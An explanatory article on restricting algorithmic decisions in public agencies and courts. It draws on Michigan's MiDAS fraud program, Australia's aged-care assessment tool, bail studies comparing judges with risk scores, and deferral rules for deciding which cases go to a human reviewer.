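# When to restrict algorithmic decisions and require a human decision-maker

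## What does it mean to restrict an algorithmic decision?

Public agencies, courts, employers, lenders and insurers use algorithms to sort people, to score them and sometimes to decide about them. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that a computer applies to data about a person, whether a page of eligibility rules or a statistical model that learned its weights from past cases. Restricting an algorithmic decision means limiting what such a procedure may settle without a person. Restrictions range from a right to complain to an official afterwards to a ban on computing the score at all. Most are based on the expectation that a person will catch the computer's mistakes. People sometimes make more mistakes than the computer did, so the right restriction depends on the kind of decision and on what the person involved can do about it.

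A fraud program in the US state of Michigan illustrates most of the terms used here. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Michigan Public (2015) reported, while the procedure was still in use, that the program flagged claims where the worker's information differed from the employer's and issued a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing it. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment. Northern Express (2025) describes one claimant, Martin, who kept a part-time job while drawing benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and because the figures didn't match, the program recorded fraud. Martin took a year and a half to clear herself and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

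Martin received an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that takes effect without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful if the person understands the output, weighs other relevant information and has the authority to change the result, though statutes and regulators draw this line differently. It was also an adverse decision, one that denies a person something, takes something away or imposes a burden. If the program had passed the mismatch to a caseworker who then decided for herself, it would have provided decision support, which is a score or recommendation that a person considers before deciding. Human review is a person's check of the algorithm's output, either before it takes effect or on appeal. Decision support and human review can look alike from outside, but a reviewer starts with an existing answer and has to find a reason to change it.

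The same software can be used in any of these roles. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017), in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, counted more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and roughly 28,000 that it had identified but in which staff had "some level" of involvement. Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings. Office procedure determines whether the same mismatch in wage records is treated as a finding of fraud or as a reason to investigate.

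In Australia the change went the other way. An assessor interviews an older person seeking care at home and enters answers about mobility, cognition and daily living into the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the tool converts the answers into scores and applies rules that put the person in one of eight funding levels. HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the result. By November, assessors had been told not to use the override function to alter someone's ongoing home support level, according to a notice in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a freedom-of-information release. (An override is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation.) New legislation and a paragraph in a manual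 turned decision support into an automated decision without requiring a change to the calculation.

Evidence that justifies using a tool for advice may not justify letting it make the decision. The same release contains a review by the consultancy Taylor Fry of trial data from 22,002 assessments. The reviewers treated the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision as an important limitation of their opinion. They also excluded from their scope the question of whether the system performed well enough to remove that person.

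### Degrees of restriction

Restrictions differ in how much of the decision they take away from the algorithm. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Restriction | What the algorithm may still do | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to appeal to a person | Decide, with immediate effect | Reconsiders the case if the affected person asks |
| Right to opt out | Decide for everyone who does not object | Decides the cases of those who object |
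| Human review before effect | Propose a decision | Confirms or changes the proposal |
| Human decision informed by a score | Supply one piece of evidence | Decides, giving the score whatever weight it deserves |
| Human decision without the score | Nothing in this decision | Decides on other evidence |
| Ban on the inference itself | Nothing, because no one may compute the score | Decides, if at all, without any such score existing |

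*The right to human decision* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, groups the main proposals into three forms: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decisions. These correspond to the first, second and fifth rows of the table. The paper counts the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some such right. A vague right is easy to endorse, however, and Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, though well known, could fit two rows, because lawyers still dispute whether it gives people a right to object or prohibits solely automated decisions in general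 (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). The practices that the EU's AI Act bans outright are examples of the bottom row.

The weakest restriction, a right to human intervention, is common. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions or attach protections to them, and 12 explicitly gave people this right, typically after the decision. The person affected must find out that something went wrong, work out why, and persist until someone looks, as Martin did for eighteen months. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, and a formal right of appeal supplies only part of it. Opting out has a different weakness, because few people will do it unless they know in advance that an algorithm will decide and the human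 route is no slower or worse than the automated one.

Protection therefore need not increase with each row of the table. A quick appeal to an official who has the file and the power to reverse the decision may help people more than a mandatory review by someone who clicks through hundreds of cases a day.

A restriction can also apply to only one outcome, such as rejection. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. In Michigan, such a rule would have let the computer clear claims with matching records but required it to send every mismatch to staff. This compromise is attractive where the harm comes from refusals, but it assumes that waiting in a queue is harmless. Australia's system has a second algorithm that sets priority for home support, and Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports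 a family's complaint that their mother, who has a progressive neurological illness, was given a wait of ten to eleven months. For someone whose condition is getting worse, such a wait is close to a refusal. One complaint does not show how often this happens.

### Three kinds of automation

How far to restrict an algorithm also depends on where its rules came from. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes software that applies rules people have written, software that imitates judgements people have made, and software that derives its own rules by predicting an outcome.

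Coding existing rules means that everyone gets the same rule applied in the same way, but translating the rules into software can go wrong. Programmers make mistakes, and they end up making policy themselves where the written policy is vague. The software can also record only facts that someone anticipated. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a system for allocating home caregivers that had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee, which was accurate but useless. MiDAS seems to have failed in a similar way. It compared two wage figures correctly and then treated the difference as fraud, though anyone who asked Martin about her arithmetic would have understood the difference.

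A developer can train a model to imitate past judgements when people made them by feel and never wrote the rules down. For example, a model can learn from graded essays to predict the grade a teacher would give. This can smooth out the differences between strict and lenient teachers, but it also copies whatever was wrong with the old grades and makes it look objective. The model may reach similar grades using different criteria. If good essays tend to use sophisticated vocabulary, a model can predict grades well by rewarding long words, without checking whether the argument is coherent. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude that such systems can be both too similar to human decision-makers and too different from them.

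Predictive optimization, as they call it, bases decisions on predictions of a chosen outcome, the target. A college that wants good students might predict each applicant's grade average and admit those with the highest predictions. The data determine which facts count and how much, so, unlike with the other two methods, there is a demonstrable reason for each criterion, which is that it helps to predict the target. Most of the doubts are then about the choice of target. Grade averages favour people who take easy classes, and a college usually wants other things besides. Police forces that want to predict crime often predict arrests, because they have records of arrests, although many crimes lead to no arrest. Arrest is then a proxy, a measurable variable that stands in for something else, and a model that predicts it very well can still serve the real goal badly.

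A clerk with a printed points table could apply rules learned in this way without a computer. A law that restricts only automated application would not cover the clerk, even though the doubt about the target is the same.

Actual systems mix these types. Australia's aged-care tool places people at funding levels from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year. Officials describe it as rule-based, and it does operate by rules. But according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, the levels are based on experts' estimates of how much support a person with given answers would need, and there is no public evidence that anyone checked those estimates against the services people later used or how they fared. So doubts about coded rules and about imitated judgement both apply to the tool.

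### Four outcomes

A yes-or-no decision can turn out in four ways. An agency that looks for fraud can accuse a guilty person or an innocent one, and it can leave a guilty person or an innocent one alone. Wrongly acting against someone, as when the agency accuses an innocent person, is a false positive. Failing to act when action was justified, as when it leaves a guilty person alone, is a false negative. The middle column of the table below gives invented figures for an agency with 10,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent. The right-hand column applies the published error rate to the computer-only Michigan cases that the state reviewed.

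| Outcome | Invented agency | Michigan, reviewed cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accused, and fraudulent (true positive) | 150 | about 1,570 |
| Accused, but honest (false positive) | 350 | about 20,860 |
| Not accused, but fraudulent (false negative) | 50 | unknown |
| Not accused, and honest (true negative) | 9,450 | unknown |

The invented agency gets 9,600 of 10,000 claims right, an accuracy of 96 per cent, yet 350 of its 500 accusations, or 70 per cent, are false. If it accused nobody, its accuracy would rise to 98 per cent, since only the 200 fraudulent claims would count as errors. A single accuracy figure hides this because honest claims vastly outnumber fraudulent ones and are easy to get right. To judge a system, one needs the separate counts and a view of how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed fraud.

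The Michigan counts come from the Associated Press (2017), which reported 22,427 reviewed cases and an error rate of 93 per cent. Counting every reversed finding as a false positive is a simplification, since an agency may drop a case that it merely cannot prove. The lower two cells are empty because the review covered only accusations, so it cannot show how much fraud the program missed. According to a later report by the Associated Press (2017), the agency had reviewed roughly half of the cases with some staff involvement by May 2017 and reversed about 44 per cent. Staff involvement may not explain the lower reversal rate, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random and the cases that reached staff may have been stronger from the start. In January 2024 a court approved a 20-million-dollar settlement for about 3,000 of the people falsely accused (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the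 Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### When is a decision human?

The definitions so far assume that one can tell who decided. In Australian aged care, a trained human interviews the applicant, and an internal email of October 2025, in a release from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, says that "assessment delegates", the officials who approve care, decide on funding levels. A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the tool's result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) adds that the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so the finding concerns who decides, not how well. The Medical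 Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing what the point of the assessors was if they could not replace the result. Assessors have real influence because they supply the answers that the algorithm uses, but they have no authority over the result.

A score can decide a case even when the official is free to depart from it. She may always follow it because she is busy or because she assumes that the computer knows something she does not. The tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong is called automation bias. The timing of human involvement also matters. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hospital whose software sorts incoming patients by predicted urgency. If no one is meaningfully involved in the sorting, it is an automated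 decision even if a doctor later treats every patient, because a patient may already have waited too long.

Language models make the line between human and algorithmic decisions harder to find, because they may give no score or recommendation. The ICO considers that summarising a meeting with generative AI will in most cases fall outside the rules on automated decisions, since a summary is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect. That seems right for the minutes of a staff meeting. But a caseworker might read only a model's summary of a claimant's file, and the summary might leave out a letter explaining how the claimant was paid. She would understand what she read and have full authority to decide either way, but she would have no other information to weigh, so the software would in effect have determined which facts she could consider.

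Some designs deliberately combine human and algorithmic decisions. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and an AI system judge each case independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. At least one human has therefore approved every outcome, but the AI system can still affect the outcome. If the first person would grant an application and the system would refuse it, the case goes to the second person, who may also refuse it. Without the system, the grant would have stood. *The right to human decision* predicts that such hybrids will blur the distinction further. In these cases, knowing who signed the decision is less useful than knowing whether a different output would have changed it, and whether the person had the information, time and authority to decide against the output.

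How strong a restriction should be depends on how often the algorithm errs compared with the person who would replace it, how serious the consequences of the errors are and who bears them, and whether either decision-maker is biased against a group. It also depends on whether the case needs contextual judgement (weighing facts and values that no fixed set of inputs covers), whether the software measures what it is supposed to measure, what the person affected is owed, and who is accountable for the result. The human may be the worse choice on any of these criteria, and requiring a human reviewer may not improve the decision.

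## Who makes more mistakes, the algorithm or the person?

Under this criterion, a court or agency compares an algorithm's error rate with that of the people who would replace it, working with the files, hours and caseloads they actually have. If a risk score is wrong about one defendant in four, that counts against the score only if the judge who would otherwise decide is wrong less often.

Human decisions can be rushed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large US city where bail judges generally decide from a short report before the hearing starts. The defendant then appears by video from the jail, the judge typically asks no questions, and the hearing usually ends in less than five minutes. People with more time can be inconsistent too. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire that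 treats the human brain as a risky new technology, cites pathologists who rated the same biopsies twice. The correlation between their first and second ratings was only 0.63, where identical ratings would give 1.

Laboratory comparisons can overstate how well people predict in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review experiments in which volunteers recruited online read a few facts about a defendant and guess whether he will reoffend. The volunteers sometimes do as well as the software. But in one well-known experiment with this result, the researchers told participants after each guess whether they had been right. Judges don't get this feedback, and volunteers in studies without it did considerably worse. The volunteers also saw only relevant facts in a fixed format, whereas a judge may have to pick them out of police reports and victims' statements.

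Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three questions that are often confused: whether a tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool can predict the outcome without outperforming judges or improving their decisions. They cite a review of six pretrial tools that found areas under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. On this measure of ranking, 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Roughly, if one defendant went on to offend and another did not, the tool gave the first a higher score 64 to 73 per cent of the time. That accuracy is modest, but judges could rank defendants less accurately.

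### From clinical judgement to bail

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the comparison in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the two methods. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the information over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a formula or other fixed procedure turns the information into an answer. Both can use the same information, including an interviewer's impressions. The comparison is therefore about which method combines information better, and a person may still be needed to gather it.

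Grove and Meehl concluded from 136 studies that mechanical prediction was almost always at least as accurate as human judgment. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that it was about 10 per cent more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of them, depending on the analysis. Where the two are about equally accurate, the formula may still be preferable if it is cheaper to run, but equal accuracy is a weak reason to replace a human decision-maker when the people affected would rather have one.

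Bail decisions gave researchers a large modern test of algorithms against judges, because courts make many of them and later learn who failed to appear. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the last. They then simulated releasing defendants in the order of the model's predictions. Crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, could have fallen by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jailing could have fallen by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime.

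According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor and jail low-risk people facing a serious charge. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the risk range, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants after those whom lenient judges jailed. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, did better than the judges, which suggests that much of their error came from inconsistency.

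Rambachan later analysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Using a model in place of judges in the cases where they made those mistakes improved outcomes. Using it in every case had mixed results, depending on how one valued the different outcomes.

### The outcomes that nobody sees

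Kleinberg and colleagues had to use a simulation because they could observe how defendants behaved only if judges had released them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, which arises when earlier decisions determine whose outcomes researchers can see.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same recorded facts. The algorithm gives all of them the same low score and would release them all. A judge with a fuller file releases 80 and jails 20. Of the 80 she releases, 8 miss court or are arrested again, which is 10 per cent. To judge the algorithm, an analyst needs the rate for all 100, but the 20 in jail had no chance to miss court or be arrested again. The simplest estimate for all 100 is also 10 per cent, which assumes that the 20 would have behaved like the other 80 because their recorded facts are the same. Whether that assumption is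 right depends on why the judge jailed them.

| Of the 20 jailed, how many would have offended | True rate if all 100 go free | Effect of assuming 10 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 per cent | Algorithm looks worse than it is |
| 2 | 10 per cent | None |
| 10 | 18 per cent | Algorithm looks better than it is |
| 20 | 28 per cent | Algorithm looks much better than it is |

If the judge noticed real warning signs, such as a threat to a witness, the lower rows are closer to the truth and the shortcut understates her skill. If she jailed people for something irrelevant, the top row may be closer, and the shortcut counts offences against the algorithm that nobody would have committed. Raw court records also favour strict judges, because they show when someone a judge freed went on to offend, but not when someone she jailed would have behaved.

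We can't observe whether jailed defendants would have offended if released, and these missing outcomes can make it impossible to tell whether judges or the algorithm make more mistakes. Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes using two extreme assumptions, first that no jailed defendant would have offended and then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

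If cases reach judges more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can then use the behavior of defendants released by a lenient judge to estimate how some of those jailed by a strict judge would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues used this method, then tried a range of assumptions about how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved.

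### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues extended the idea in a 2025 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had built its own risk tool and tested it on local defendants. The tool awards points for factors such as age at first arrest, past convictions and pending charges, then converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It then recommends release, release with regular check-ins, or detention. Judges saw the recommendation and were free to reject it for any reason. They overrode it in 12 per cent of the cases where the tool recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention.

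To fill in the missing outcomes, the researchers imagined a judge who releases everyone with a score below some cutoff. Because the shift schedule assigns cases almost at random, the misconduct rate among the defendants she released would be the true rate for everyone below that cutoff. Real judges come close to releasing everyone in some groups but not in others. So the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a series of cutoffs to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each possible release rate.

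They could then calculate the effect of a judge's discretion:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released − estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

A judge who frees 85 per cent of her defendants is compared with the algorithm set to free 85 per cent. If she ranks defendants as the algorithm does but prefers a more lenient cutoff, her result is zero. A positive result means she picked the wrong people to release, given how many she released.

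On average, judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's (standard error 0.5), an increase equal to about 15 per cent of the average misconduct rate. After allowing for chance, an estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. With a stricter method that relied less on extrapolation, the share was at least 87 per cent.

The paper also contains a stranger claim, that 69 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. This is much less certain, with a standard error of 14.1 points. The claim rests on comparing the 15.9 per cent of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the estimated rate if the court had released everybody, which is 14.7 per cent. Judges jailed 17 per cent of defendants, and taken literally, these rates mean that the group they released was riskier than if they had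 jailed no one. But the gap is 1.2 points, and the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of 1.0 point.

Bail is an unusually clean test because the law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the comparison leaves out no other aim they could lawfully pursue. In case judges cared mainly about serious offences, the researchers also gave those more weight than missed court dates, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A sentencing judge would be harder to assess, because she may properly care about punishment and deterrence as well as risk.

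The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify them reliably, so the researchers compared a group more likely to beat the algorithm with the rest. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts behind its score similarly, but they differed in how they used the other information in the file. Judges in the weaker group were more likely to hold people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whom a pretrial officer had flagged for aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

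Other defendants' cases also affected the weaker judges' decisions. After a hearing for a defendant who had been released before trial and then arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

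The stronger judges were also 9.3 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions for release and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. Some of the stronger judges' advantage may therefore have nothing to do with prediction. Sending a defendant to treatment may make him less likely to miss court, which a better score would not do.

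Judges who performed well in one half of their cases tended to perform well in the other half, so skill explains at least part of the difference between judges. But experience, party and legal training did not identify the better judges. Only a past in law enforcement helped to tell them apart, and judges with that background were less likely to be among the better ones. A court that wants to leave overrides to its best judges would have to measure judges' results to find them.

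### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the arrested person go without a deposit. The assessment uses age and criminal history to calculate scores for missing court, new crime and new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The court showed the assessment to the judge in a random half of cases. The published results are interim and cover 1,891 first arrests, around 40 per cent of the cases in the trial.

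The goal was to compare three systems: the judge alone, the judge with the assessment, and the assessment alone. A false positive here is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again after a signature bond, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again. Selective labels conceal false positives, but random assignment still makes it possible to measure the *difference* in false positives between the first two systems.

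Suppose that 75 in every 100 people would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows the true number, but random assignment should make it the same with and without the assessment. If judges alone give signature bonds to 50 of the 75, and judges with the assessment give them to 53, the assessment has prevented 3 false positives. The answer would still be 3 if the total were 80. Researchers can count the 50 and the 53 because those people went free and were not arrested.

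Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the assessment made no statistically significant difference, at the 95 per cent level, to total errors, false positives or false negatives, either overall or for men, women, white or non-white people. They describe their estimates as relatively precise. Part of the explanation is that judges changed few decisions, which limits how many errors even good advice can prevent. Seeing the recommendation raised their agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in eighteen.

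No court let the assessment decide alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results for the third system. That range still showed substantially more false positives than the judge produced, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. Letting the assessment decide would therefore have led to more unnecessary cash bail without clearly identifying more people who went on to offend.

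Whether that makes it worse overall depends on what a false positive costs. The researchers use a weighted total:

expected loss = share of false negatives + *c* × share of false positives

Here *c* is the weight given to one unnecessary cash bail relative to one release that ends in an arrest. The judge was reliably better than the assessment when *c* was at least 1.78. Below that, including when both errors count equally, the data were inconclusive. The assessment was not reliably better at any value of *c* between 0.01 and 100.

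The researchers also searched for a combined rule that would use the assessment only where it helped. The best rule they found, which showed judges the assessment only for people with high scores on all three risks, lowered the error rate by only one percentage point.

They then gave the same recorded facts to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too produced substantially more false positives than the judge in every group they examined. Llama 3 is far behind the language models of late 2026, so its result is poor evidence about them. A newer model might set a less harsh threshold, but given the same few facts about age and criminal record, it would still lack whatever else the judge knew. Letting it read the whole file would be a different and perhaps fairer test.

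### How both results can be right

In one city, the algorithm outperformed nine in ten judges, but in Dane County the judge wrongly labeled fewer people as risky than the algorithm did. The most important difference between the two studies is whether the researchers adjusted for strictness. In the first, Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cutoff until it released as many people as each judge. In the second, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the algorithm's recommendations as issued, which were harsher than the judge's decisions.

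An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 people arrested, 25 would offend if released without bail.

| Decision-maker | Cash bail | False positives | False negatives | Total errors | Offenders among those released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 17 | 29 | 21 per cent |
| Algorithm as issued | 40 | 24 | 9 | 33 | 15 per cent |
| Same algorithm, cutoff moved | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 19 per cent |

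With its original cutoff, this algorithm makes more errors than the judge and twice as many false positives. If the cutoff is changed so that it recommends cash bail as often as the judge does, the algorithm makes fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the judge. It ranks people better than the judge does, but its original cutoff is bad. We don't know whether the Dane County assessment would improve in this way, because Ben-Michael and colleagues did not test it at the judge's rate.

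The studies also use different human baselines. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score in every case, so Angelova and colleagues could measure whether the judges improved on the algorithm, but not whether they would have done worse without it. The main comparison in Dane County, between decisions made with and without a score, does test that. A score can be more accurate than the judges who receive it and still not improve their decisions, because they may ignore it when it is right and, through automation bias, follow it when it is wrong.

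The tools and outcomes also differed. The city's tool was built for the population the judges used it on. Angelova and colleagues counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct, while the main Dane County results cover only new crime. The Dane County judges may also have been better, since skill varied so widely among the 62 judges in the other study.

The city study has twenty times as many cases as the trial, but its conclusion depends on extrapolating to defendants whom judges seldom released. The trial can compare judges with and without the assessment without extrapolating, but it covers only one county. Neither study supports a general rule about whether judges or algorithms make fewer mistakes at bail hearings. A court choosing between them would need to test its own tool, at the cutoff it plans to use, against its own judges.

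### Outside the courtroom

Findings on doctors and managers are mostly similar to those on the 62 judges. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and colleagues on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which doctors have treatment guidelines. Most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines could not be justified by any measurable difference in how much patients would benefit, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. In hiring, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees.

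Other medical evidence favours discretion. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew better when the guidelines did not fit. Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not increase correct decisions on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

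In other fields, as in medicine, a professional's freedom to override a rule does not show that the overrides help, but the size of the effect in medicine does not carry over. A hospital can record a stroke whether or not the doctor prescribed a drug, so it has an outcome for every patient, though only under the treatment that patient received. A court has no comparable record for someone in jail, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Courts and lenders can therefore use a score for years without finding out how many of their refusals were mistakes.

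## How do the stakes decide which cases should go to a person?

An agency that has compared error rates can still divide its caseload between software and staff instead of giving it all to whichever errs less. The usual advice is to send high-stakes cases to staff. Legislators often define high stakes by listing fields, such as employment or credit, but this doesn't help much with individual cases, because refusing a small overdraft and refusing a mortgage are both credit decisions. To sort cases, the agency needs to know how much harm a mistake would do, which depends on severity, reversibility, the difference between the two kinds of error, and the number of people one fault can affect.

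### What a mistake costs

Severity is the harm an error does if no one corrects it. In Michigan, a false finding of fraud was more severe than a false finding of overpayment would have been, because it also carried a penalty.

Reversibility depends on how much of the harm a correction can undo and on how likely a correction is. In a hypothetical example, a false fraud finding costs the claimant 12,000 if it stands and 2,000 if an appeal overturns it, and appeals overturn three in ten false findings. The average cost is 0.3 × 2,000 + 0.7 × 12,000 = 9,000. If a better appeals office overturned nine in ten, the average would fall to 3,000 with no change to the software.

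The two errors are also seldom equally harmful. If a missed fraud does 1,000 units of harm and a false accusation does 9,000, accusing someone makes sense only when the probability of fraud is above 9,000 / (9,000 + 1,000), or 90 per cent. This asymmetry determines which predictions a person should check. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied software that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They gave a missed warm day a weight of 100, a false alarm 3 and an expert's review 1. If the expert is always right, a prediction of "safe" is worth reviewing when it has more than a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, but an alarm only when it has more than a 33 per cent chance. Using a single confidence threshold for both would send the expert too many alarms or too few predictions of "safe".

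The stakes also depend on reach, which is how many people the same error can affect. A caseworker who misunderstands fortnightly pay harms her own claimants, while the same misunderstanding in software can harm everyone who is paid fortnightly. Severity, reversibility and asymmetry all fit into a calculation about one case, but reach doesn't, which complicates the calculation later.

### The deferral rule

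Deferral is a rule by which a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Let *p* be the probability that adverse action is justified. If the machine acts, it risks a false positive, and if it does nothing, it risks a false negative. Assuming it picks the cheaper option:

machine's expected loss = the smaller of (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive and *p* × cost of a false negative

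A person takes time and makes mistakes too. Let *a* be the share of unjustified cases in which she acts anyway, and *b* the share of justified cases in which she fails to act:

loss with review = cost of review + *a* × (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive + *b* × *p* × cost of a false negative

A person should decide a case when the machine's expected loss is greater than the expected loss with review. In an invented example, a false positive costs 9,000, a false negative costs 1,000 and a review costs 60. The reviewer is wrong in 8 per cent of cases of either kind.

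| *p* | Machine acts | Machine does nothing | Person reviews | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 6,300 | 300 | 588 | Machine, by doing nothing |
| 0.90 | 900 | 900 | 204 | Person |
| 0.95 | 450 | 950 | 172 | Person |
| 0.995 | 45 | 995 | 143 | Machine, by acting |

At *p* = 0.95, the loss is 450 if the machine decides and 172 if a person reviews the case. At *p* = 0.995, the loss is 45 if the machine decides and about 143 with review, of which 60 is the reviewer's time and 80 comes from the guilty people she would wrongly clear. A person should decide whenever *p* is between about 0.48 and 0.98.

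A good appeals office narrows that range. If it reduces the loss from a false positive from 9,000 to 3,000, the expected loss at *p* = 0.95 is 150 for the machine and 148 for review, so checking the case beforehand is barely worthwhile.

The result also depends heavily on the reviewer's independence. Suppose she tends to agree with the machine, as reviewers often do, and confirms 70 per cent of its false positives. At *p* = 0.95, review now costs 60 for her time, 315 for the false accusations she confirms and 76 for the frauds she wrongly clears. The total is 451, against 450 without review. Among the cases where the machine proposes to act, review now lowers the total cost only when *p* is between 0.90 and just under 0.95.

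Yu and colleagues found a similar break-even point in their river data, using simulated reviewers. The software was right on about 93 per cent of the days it passed to them. Reviewers who were right 90 per cent of the time lowered the accuracy of the whole system from 92.7 to 91.3 per cent, and reviewers who were right 95 per cent of the time raised it to 93.6. To improve accuracy, a reviewer therefore has to be right more often than the software on the cases she receives. Her accuracy across all cases isn't enough to tell whether she will be, because the cases the software passes on may be hard for her too.

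### From Chow's reject rule to learning to defer

The idea is older than machine learning in public agencies. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer, and how the system's error rate changes as it declines more often. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a form of the rule in which the system declines when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds a fixed cost of declining. This is the deferral rule with a reviewer who never errs. Such a reviewer, at 60 a case, would get every case in the example between 0.06 and 0.993. Chow's rule doesn't include the person who handles the case next, so it can't account for whether she is tired, biased or worse than the machine.

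*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compares an algorithm with doctors at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. Several doctors had graded each image separately, and a group had then discussed it and agreed on a grade, which the researchers treated as correct. They set the algorithm's cutoff so that it referred as many patients as the doctors did, which removed the difference in strictness that complicated the bail studies.

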